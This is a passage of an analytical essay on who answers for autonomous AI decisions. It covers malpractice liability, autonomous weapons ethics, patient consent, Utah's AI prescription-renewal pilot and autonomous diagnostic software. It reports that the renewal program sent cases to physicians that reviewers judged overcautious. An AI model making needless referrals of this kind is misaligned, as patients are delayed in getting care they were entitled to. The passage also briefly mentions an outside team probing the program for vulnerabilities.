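Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. A program had recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the advice was standard, Americans rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. German physicians rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the advice was nonstandard, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally.

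These results count against the fear that doctors must reject nonstandard advice to protect themselves. But even the lowest average rating was on the reasonable side of the scale, so the study doesn't show that most jurors would find any of these doctors liable. The physician sample was also too small to rule out an advantage of up to two-thirds of a point for accepting nonstandard advice.

The effect may be larger when a program detects something the doctor missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. In a case where the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, about 56 percent sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50 percent when AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly 75 percent when AI had found it. When AI had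 also missed the bleed, telling people how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient to about a third.

In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team varied how the radiologist worked. Nearly 75 percent of mock jurors thought a radiologist who reviewed the scan once had failed in their duty, compared with 53 percent for one who reviewed it twice, though the error and the harm were the same. Jurors may reasonably see a second review as a sign of care, but a hospital that added one only to impress them would reduce its doctors' legal risk without necessarily making patients safer.

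None of these participants sat through a trial or deliberated with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. The direction of the effect still matters, because lawsuits come from a very unrepresentative set of decisions. In the British breast-screening study, arbitrators were usually right when they overruled the software's recommendation to call a woman back, but only the women they were wrong about could claim in court that the software had flagged their cancer. A radiologist who wanted to avoid being sued would recall nearly everyone the software flagged, and many healthy women would be called back unnecessarily.

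When a system acts alone, there may be no doctor's decision for a court to judge. A patient could sue the hospital for choosing or monitoring the system carelessly, or sue the manufacturer. *Product liability* can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. They have also often let makers of drugs and devices satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, a defence that makes little sense if no doctor is involved. Utah has further complicated liability in its pilot by waiving some professional conduct rules.

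European Union rules adopted in 2024 are clearer. They treat software, including AI, as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product is defective if the patient shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a program is defective. If a program misses 1 cancer in 100 and the best alternative misses 3, a patient whose cancer it misses may have been harmed by a good product that nobody used carelessly. That patient could then get nothing under either malpractice or product liability law, which is the strongest reason for a fund that pays patients without requiring proof of fault.

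### The commander, the state and the victims

Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The treaty of the International Criminal Court applies the doctrine to commanders who knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can also settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon.

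The chain of command shows who had which duties, but the criminal doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to machines, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime and a weapon can't form a criminal intention. A commander who used an autonomous weapon to attack civilians on purpose would be directly guilty of a war crime. One who deployed it carelessly might not be, because the International Criminal Court's treaty normally requires intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, and a country's own military law can punish negligence, so the outcome depends partly on which court hears the case.

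States can't escape responsibility as easily. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any soldier is to blame, and even if software chose the target. Additional Protocol I requires a state that breaks the rules of war to pay compensation where the case demands it. But a civilian death can be lawful under the rule of proportionality, and states commonly argue that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is lawful as well.

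Victims who could prove a breach would still struggle to find a court to hear their claim. Their own country's courts usually can't try a foreign state for what its forces did in a war, a rule that the International Court of Justice upheld in 2012 in a dispute between Germany and Italy. The attacker's courts are often closed to them too. In 2016, Germany's highest civil court rejected claims by relatives of people killed in a 2009 air strike that a German colonel ordered on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan. US law bars most claims arising from combat. If victims receive anything, it is usually a voluntary payment made without admitting liability.

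In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military had followed Ahmadi's car for hours and wrongly concluded that it was carrying explosives. An Air Force investigation found mistakes but no violation of law, and the military punished nobody. It offered the family condolence payments.

People made every important decision in that strike, so replacing them with a machine would have removed less accountability than Sparrow's argument implies. The investigators could at least ask the people involved what they had seen and why they believed it. An autonomous weapon can't answer these questions, but it can store its video, its estimates and the settings its commanders chose. Those records might be more reliable than a crew's memory if the army kept them and let outsiders examine them.

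### Blaming the person who approved

Putting a person in the loop seems to close the responsibility gap, because someone has always approved the decision. But that person can take the blame for a failure and so protect the system and the organization behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

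In May 2016, a driver died when a Tesla in its "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected. As Nyholm recounts, Tesla stressed that the customer was "always in control and responsible". A Therac-25 operator failed to notice that the machine was about to overdose a patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the operator had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with safety.

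Sparrow saw that human approval would not remove the problem. If a fighter pilot destroys an aircraft because software wrongly marked it as hostile, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame. The pilot meets some of the usual conditions for blame, having influenced the outcome and perhaps been free to hold fire, but had no way of knowing that the label was wrong. An analyst who sees only the program's label has no way of knowing either. A physician rushing through prescription renewals may have the patient's history but no time to read it.

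In such cases, much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job, set the pace or decided what the screen would show. But a physician who approved the recommendation shares the blame if they could have refused to work at that pace, or had time to check and didn't.

Planted errors can help show whether a reviewer who missed a mistake was careless or unlucky. If competent reviewers working under the same conditions catch nine out of ten errors of that kind, the reviewer should have to explain the miss. If they catch only one in ten, nearly anyone would have missed it, and the manager should have to explain why they relied on the check.

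## Consent, dignity and the objection to killing by machine

Even if an autonomous weapon made fewer errors than soldiers, and a named officer answered for each mistake, many people would still think it wrong to let it kill. Fewer would object to an equally accurate program that renews prescriptions, partly because a patient can agree to its use.

### Soldiers without fear or anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could make war less cruel. He points out that a robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain. It can also combine more sensor data than a person can, and report crimes by the soldiers it works with. Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a component that blocks any strike the laws of war forbid.

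Arkin's evidence is mostly about people. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10 percent admitted mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels.

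The survey shows that soldiers could behave much better, and the link between misconduct and anger suggests that removing anger would help. But it can't show that a robot would do better. It covered abuses that drones don't commit, such as kicking people, and didn't measure misidentification, the mistake drones are most likely to make. Arkin concedes that it is "too early to tell" whether the project will succeed, partly because software that can tell fighters from civilians still has to be developed.

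Anger also doesn't explain every atrocity. Arkin's own list of reasons people kill civilians includes strategic usefulness and forcing a population to comply. It is often leaders who decide to kill for these reasons, and a weapon without feelings would carry out their decisions without hesitation. The governor would be little protection, since those leaders could switch it off. *Crimes of dispassion*, by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz (2023), argues that autonomous weapons make killing more routine and so erode moral restraint in the people who use them.

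Sparrow, who raised the responsibility gap in war, replies to Arkin in *Robots and respect* (2016). Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might outperform people against submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area, but doubts that they could do so in a city, or that they could recognize a wounded soldier who is out of the fight. Sparrow also questions Arkin's comparison of these weapons with human soldiers, because someone who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse this by saying that others kill three. That is true of negligence, but Arkin's comparison is the right one for an army choosing between two careful methods, since the army still has to ask which one endangers fewer civilians. The evidence needed to make that comparison is missing.

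### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that no improvement in technology could remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post by John Danaher, explains their first argument:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write that judgement down as a complete set of rules.
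2. They can't, because any set of rules will give the wrong answer in some cases.
3. A machine therefore can't exercise moral judgement.

Danaher replied that a machine could learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. That reply looks stronger now, since nobody wrote the rules by which language models answer moral questions. Whether those answers amount to judgement is still open to dispute.

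Their other argument is that a machine can't act for the right reasons even when it picks the right target. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the value of human life. Many people would be uneasy about sending an army of such soldiers to fight, however well they behaved. They argue that a machine is worse in one respect, because it has no beliefs or desires and so acts for no reasons.

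Danaher tests the objection by comparing a soldier of sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time with a machine that does so 5 percent of the time. Over 100 strikes, using the soldier means 15 more wrong targets. It would be hard to justify that to the victims by describing the soldier's motives. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh their objection, so their objection doesn't support an absolute ban.

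The objection that a machine can't act for the right reasons also implies that it can't act for the wrong ones, as Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. Young argues in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) that such a machine is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for good reasons but may not.

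The relevant reasons may be the commander's, just as people judge the gunner's reasons because a shell has none. *A case for “killer robots”* describes a similar proposal by the philosopher Susanne Burri, that a conscientious commander should deploy a weapon of this kind only where it can recognize conditions that make killing permissible. This is a good answer for a weapon that hunts warships in a closed area, but it is less convincing for one that searches a town, because the commander can't foresee whom it will find or why it will choose them.

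### Three complaints about dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that no one should take a life without an informed human decision about that life. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms "reduce people to data points". Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin.

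These are different complaints. Asaro objects that nobody has considered the victim, but this is also true of some older weapons. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away usually doesn't know who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow admits that if those weapons are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon would not be. The comparison doesn't show that autonomous weapons are acceptable, since many people think mines are wrong too.

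The objection that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points also applies to human decision-makers. An analyst who selects a target from a pattern of phone calls has reduced someone to data without an algorithm. It matters more to the victim whether the data are good enough and whether anyone looks for contrary evidence.

Sparrow objects to what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is wrong even though the dead feel nothing, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on convention. Sparrow thinks widespread revulsion at killer robots shows that using them is deeply disrespectful by present conventions.

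The philosopher Richard Dean accepts part of this objection in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, a collection edited by Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023). He concludes that respect for people's attitudes counts against autonomous weapons, but usually matters less than saving lives. Suppose an enemy nation believed that copper contaminates the soul and asked its opponents not to use copper bullets. Dean thinks the opponents would have some reason to agree if other bullets worked as well, but that this reason would be outweighed if copper bullets could end the war sooner with much less suffering. Similarly, someone who respects a custom against touching strangers with the left hand should still use both hands to pull a stranger from a burning car.

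Leonard Kahn, another philosopher in the collection, argues that dignity can even require such weapons. In his example, an army fighting a just war has to take a position to stop mass atrocities. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but an advanced weapon could reliably tell civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks the army must use the weapon. He reaches the same conclusion if the soldiers are disciplined but the weapon is even more accurate.

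Kahn grants that killing by robot may express contempt. Most people would happily send a robot to kill disease-carrying vermin in a derelict building, which is why sending one against humans seems insulting. But Kahn distinguishes *basic* dignity, which torture and slavery violate, from less urgent kinds. On this account, protecting civilians comes first because failing to protect them violates basic dignity, while expressing contempt for fighters does not.

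Kahn does little to defend this ranking, and the fighters suffer the insult while the civilians get the protection. The ranking is still plausible, because most people would rather a stranger be insulted than a civilian die. The examples refute the claim that dignity always forbids autonomous weapons, but they don't justify any existing weapon, because they assume a high level of accuracy. In 2022, Kahn thought autonomous weapons had that accuracy in few contexts, if any.

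### The enemy who might be spared

Mercy in war means sparing someone whom one is entitled to kill. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. The man seemed to him a fellow creature and not a fascist. He was a lawful target, so a weapon that obeyed the laws of war perfectly could have killed him. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, mention the fear that war will become crueller if armies leave the fighting to machines incapable of empathy.

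Arkin cites a claim that only 15 percent of American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy during an engagement. He uses it to show how hard it is to make people fight. Historians doubt the figure, but if it is even roughly right, it may also show how often soldiers prefer not to kill.

Engineers could program some restraint into a weapon, for instance by forbidding it to shoot anyone who is unarmed or running away. A person spared by such a rule would survive even though nobody had felt pity. But a soldier can also be moved to mercy by something the engineers didn't think to include in the rules.

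Soldiers who have the discretion to spare people also have the power to abuse them. No one knows how often each happens, but suppose that soldiers in a campaign would spare 30 lawful targets out of pity and kill 20 civilians out of rage. A weapon that did neither would cause 10 more deaths in total but 20 fewer wrongful ones. In this example, someone who cares most about the rights of civilians should prefer the weapon, and someone who counts every death equally should prefer the soldiers.

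Mercy may matter most when the order is wrong. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it, and some may refuse. Weapons that always obey would remove the possibility of refusal, even if they were very accurate.

### What a patient can authorize

Surgery is normally an assault unless the patient consents to it. A patient can also consent to let a program decide something about their care. The consent is valid if they are capable of making the choice, know what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. They don't have to understand how the program works, any more than they have to understand how an anaesthetic works.

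They do need the facts that could change their answer. For a program that renews blood-pressure prescriptions, these include:

- that software will make the decision, and whether a physician will review it
- how often it makes serious mistakes, and which kinds of patient its tests left out
- what it is trying to achieve, such as longer life or fewer side effects
- how to reach a human clinician, and how long that would take

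A form that mentions only that "AI may assist in your care" provides none of this.

The law often requires less. British doctors must disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, and many US states have a similar rule. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen nonetheless concluded in 2020 that American doctors generally didn't have to tell patients that AI had helped with a decision. Some states have since added disclosure duties. Since January 2025, California has required a notice on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, along with instructions for contacting a person. No notice is required if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message, so even a hurried review can mean the patient isn't told that AI wrote it.

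A patient's consent can justify using a program only if there is already evidence that the program works well enough to offer. Similarly, regulators don't let unqualified surgeons operate on willing patients, because patients can't easily judge competence and desperate ones may accept almost anything.

Patients must also be able to refuse treatment. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a dilemma from research by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. In the published experiments, participants (2,150 in all) preferred nurses who respected the refusal, and found forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human. Wariness about machines in medicine may therefore depend partly on whether the patient has consented.

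### A right to a human clinician

A patient may have good reasons to prefer a human doctor even if a program is more accurate. They may want to discuss a frightening diagnosis, or simply not want a machine to decide. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. European data-protection law similarly restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and even people who explicitly consent to such a decision can ask for human intervention.

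A right to refuse a program is easier to justify than a right to have a human instead, because other patients also need that human's time. The extra work depends on how many patients ask for a human. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. If 5 percent of women chose the old system of two human readers, the reduction would still be about 42 percent. If half of them did, it would fall to 22 percent. A screening service could offer the choice if few women took it, but might have to set a longer wait or some other limit if many did.

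Patients can still validly consent to using a diagnostic program when no clinician is available and refusing may mean going without care, just as they can consent to taking the only effective drug. But it matters whether the people offering the program caused the lack of alternatives. A health service that dismisses a village's nurse and then asks patients to accept the program has reduced their choices, unlike a charity that brings the program to a remote village as an additional option. The patients' agreement permits their own treatment, but the health service can't cite it as support for dismissing the nurse.

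Doctors can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without consent if the treatment is necessary and they know of no refusal. The same reasoning allows them to use a program if it is the best help available. Evidence about the program's accuracy is then more important, because the justification is the patient's interests and the patient can't weigh the risk themselves.

### People who never agreed

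The people an autonomous weapon endangers have not accepted its error rate and can't ask for a human to decide instead. An army therefore has to justify the risk to them on grounds other than their consent.

Skerker and colleagues think soldiers on opposing sides may kill each other because each can be seen as having agreed to give up the right not to be a target in return for permission to target the enemy. On their account, soldiers give up this right only to moral agents, who can understand the value of a life. An officer therefore may not pass the permission to kill to a machine, just as an accountant whom a client allows to see private documents may not pass them to another firm.

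Skerker and colleagues reply to the comparison with shells by saying that an autonomous weapon, unlike a gun, selects its own target. But no soldier ever signed the agreement their theory relies on, so its terms depend on what soldiers could reasonably accept. If autonomous weapons killed fewer soldiers who were trying to surrender, both sides might reasonably allow them. Skerker and colleagues offer the theory mainly to explain why people find killing by robot repugnant, not to convince sceptics. In a footnote, one of the three admits to not finding death by robot worse than death by terrorist.

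Another defence of autonomous weapons appeals to what civilians prefer. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. People might likewise prefer accurate autonomous weapons to badly trained young soldiers. Sparrow replies that this "consent" is coerced, because the attacker creates the danger and then offers a less deadly version of it. Sparrow is right about consent, but the preference is still evidence of what matters to the people in danger, and it would be odd for an army to ignore it out of respect for their dignity.

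A population that a weapon defends has a better claim to authorize it. If a city's voters approve an automatic system that shoots down rockets, they accept the risk that debris will fall on them or that the system will hit one of their own aircraft. Their approval gives the system political authority but not the consent of each person, since some residents will have voted against it and children and visitors had no vote. Communities nevertheless accept many shared risks this way, such as those from roads and power stations.

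Voters who choose an autonomous weapon can't accept its risks on behalf of people on the other side, such as villagers whose roads it will search. An invaded country is a harder case, because its government may use such weapons in its own occupied territory. The government represents the people there and may be trying to free them, but they face the risk while voters elsewhere in the country get much of the protection. The government would need strong evidence that the weapon endangered people there less than the other ways of driving out the invader.

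### What surveys have found

Patients tend to welcome AI as long as a doctor remains in charge. In 2023, Felix Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). About 58 percent had a positive view of AI in health care, but 73 percent preferred physicians to lead decisions, even if that made the decisions slightly less accurate. In an April 2025 survey of about 1,650 US adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49 percent were uncomfortable with clinicians using AI tools rather than their experience alone. That question was about doctors using AI, so it doesn't measure willingness to let a program act alone.

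Opinion on autonomous weapons is more negative. Dean cites a 2013 American survey in which 39 percent strongly opposed weapons that fire without a human in the loop and 16 percent somewhat opposed them. An Ipsos survey of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, published in 2021, found 42 percent strongly opposed and 19 percent somewhat opposed. Two-thirds of the opponents, about 41 percent of everyone asked, agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Dean considers this weak evidence of widespread revulsion. Both surveys also predate the heavy use of drones in Ukraine since 2022, which may have shifted opinion in either direction.

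The wording of survey questions affects the answers. The Ipsos question mentioned that the United Nations was reviewing the moral implications of these weapons, which may have prompted some people to think of moral objections. In a 2016 American study, Michael Horowitz found that support rose when people read that other countries were developing such weapons. Neither survey described a particular system with a known error rate, and people may answer differently when asked about one.

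Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle what is permissible. If 73 percent of patients want a physician to decide, that is a good reason to keep physicians available, but not to stop other patients from using a program instead. If 80 percent of a country's voters supported an autonomous weapon, the people it might kill would still not have consented to it.

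## Medical systems in use and the power they have been given

Most medical software still only informs or recommends. A few systems are now allowed to act on a patient's case before any clinician looks at it, and the authorities that allowed this asked for very different kinds of evidence.

### What Utah allowed

On 6 January 2026, Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic would become "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills" (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The state hoped that faster renewals would keep patients from running out of medicine. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

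The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a contract signed in October 2025, sets the terms. According to Healthesystems, it covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The program may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Doctronic also excluded injectable drugs. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

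Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of the drugs low-risk. The list includes low-risk products such as vitamin D and hay-fever tablets, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. An error rate that would be harmless for vitamin D could be unacceptable for flecainide.

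To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The program checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working and any side effects, as well as other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the program approves it.

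The program has to refer a case to a physician if information conflicts, if the case is complex or if the patient's condition suggests that the drug is causing harm. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The program gains power in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The Deseret News (2026) reports that the program must complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before leaving the first phase, which is stricter than the contract. That is sensible, since 250 uneventful renewals of cholesterol drugs show little about blood thinners. Even 250 renewals without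 a failure would only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.2 percent.

The contract lists the program's rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah's second pilot, in which software from Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, does set minimums. Physicians must agree with more than 98 percent of the software's first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The software may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must immediately refer anyone who is pregnant or shows signs of suicidality or mania.

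Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's software authorizes a renewal. It also agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if they relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a physician who had no part in the decision. The program is exempt from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Patients who are harmed keep their legal remedies, federal law still applies, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

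### What the first results measure

In May, the state published results from the program's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the program recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent. They judged 31 percent of the referrals overcautious. Out of 100 requests, physicians would have approved about 66 of the program's renewals and delayed 6 to get more information, while 19 referrals were justified and 9 were unnecessary.

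Doctronic also gives a figure of 97 percent. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, this counts every renewal that either of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first didn't approve. This procedure can only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the approved renewals, and a second physician might have objected to some of them.

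Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, and neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If physicians reviewed 100 recommendations, an observed agreement of 91 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 84 to 95 percent. If they reviewed 400, the range would narrow to about 88 to 93 percent.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so they had a reason to want the program to succeed. They also worked from the information the program had gathered, so they could notice that a blood test was missing but not a symptom the program never asked about. They may also have been inclined to accept a recommendation already on the screen. A better test would have outside physicians interview some of the same patients without seeing the program's answer.

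Even perfect agreement with physicians would not show that patients did well, because a physician and the program might both renew a thyroid drug at a dose that no longer suits the patient. To learn whether the pilot helps, the state would have to compare the pilot's patients with similar people who renew in the usual way, and count how many in each group run out of medicine, have bad reactions or go to hospital. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and it said the disagreements between the program and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to trick the program had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards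 made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians had found some referrals overcautious. That would lower the program's threshold for renewing, and the 91 percent figure would then apply to a version patients no longer used.

### The medical board's objection

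In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the program was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) made a similar argument to the state in May.

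The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the program was already "operating safely at the standard of care". It added that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and it invited the board, whose role is advisory, to examine the data.

This is a good answer for the first phase, when the software only recommends, but it doesn't address the board's main concern, renewal without a clinician's judgement. The state's letter describes the random checks of the third phase as continued clinical oversight, but like any periodic review, they would come too late for a patient already harmed by a bad renewal.

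However, the board's standard may be higher than ordinary practice. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If that is right, a program that asks about side effects every time could be more careful than the physician it replaces. Its main disadvantage is that it may lack laboratory results and physicians' notes. Public documents don't show that it has access to either, according to a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Some drugs on the list, including levothyroxine for the thyroid, are safe only with regular blood tests, and the commentary warns that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The program asks patients whether they have had their tests, but they may not remember or may not know the results.

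In June the Utah Medical Board (2026) discussed setting up a group to work with the state's AI office. One member, James Sutton, objected that the discussion had started from "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". Fierce Healthcare reports that the board and the office have since formed a joint working group.

### The pilot at the end of 2026

In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Later figures make it very unlikely that the whole program has done so. According to Nonalgorithmic, journalists obtained data showing that patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. With so few completed renewals, at most two of the nine drug classes could have reached 250 each.

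Most people who asked for a refill didn't get one from the program, since 600 is only 26 percent of 2,317. That share is far below the 72 percent, probably because the larger total includes requests that never reached a full assessment, such as when the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up.

Ten volunteer clinicians have begun checking the results in an independent review for the state. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the program over a safety concern. Thirteen out of 600 would be about 2 percent, and the true share is higher because fewer than 600 renewals were complete. The 13 patients were not necessarily harmed, because a physician can stop a bad renewal in the first phase. But a rate of 2 percent would be worrying in a program about to lose that protection, and it would allow no other disagreements under the 98 percent standard that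 Legion has to meet.

On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running under its state agreement and mentioned no move to renewals without review. The contract's first twelve months ended in October, so the pilot is presumably in the one extension the contract allows, which can last up to a year.

Utah has been giving AI new tasks. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state had four such pilots by October and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined. The new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). The acne program, unlike Doctronic's, may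 issue first prescriptions, but a doctor must review every case, according to *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026).

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

US regulators gave software a narrower power eight years earlier, on stronger evidence. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, but many patients skip the yearly eye exam that would detect the damage in time. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina in an ordinary clinic, without a specialist having to look at them. If it finds more than mild disease, its output is an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in 12 months.

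The evidence came from a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse results for 819. The program had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent, above the targets of 85 and 82.5 percent that the researchers had set in advance. It gave a result for 96 percent of the patients whose eyes it could have assessed.

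Doctronic's figures measure whether physicians approved of its program's work. The eye trial checked the accuracy of its program's results against diagnoses by an independent reading centre. The centre used wider photographs and scans of the retina that the program never received, so the researchers could count the cases the program missed.

About a quarter of the trial's patients had the disease. In a clinic where only 1 patient in 10 has it, about half of the program's referrals would be false alarms, even with the same accuracy. As in breast screening, a false alarm leads only to a further examination. A missed case is worse because the patient may wait a year for the next test.

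The FDA has also cleared competitors to the program, which is now called LumineticsCore. American insurers have had a billing code for such tests since 2021, but early use was light. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found about 15,000 claims for these tests up to mid-2023, while some 38 million people in the US have diabetes.

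There is also evidence that the program gets more people examined. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22 percent of those referred. Of the patients with an abnormal AI result, 64 percent then saw an eye doctor. The trial didn't measure whether this improved anyone's sight.

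### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it is highly confident that they are normal. It leaves all other X-rays to a person. Researchers have tested this way of dividing cases between machine and clinician in breast screening, but ChestLink is allowed to decide only that an X-ray is normal.

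*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested the program on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Radiologists who re-examined the images for the study found 1,100 of them abnormal. The program passed 1,090 of these (99.1 percent) on to a person, while the hospitals' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in about 72 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the program's advantage, because radiologists may deliberately leave minor or familiar findings out of a report.

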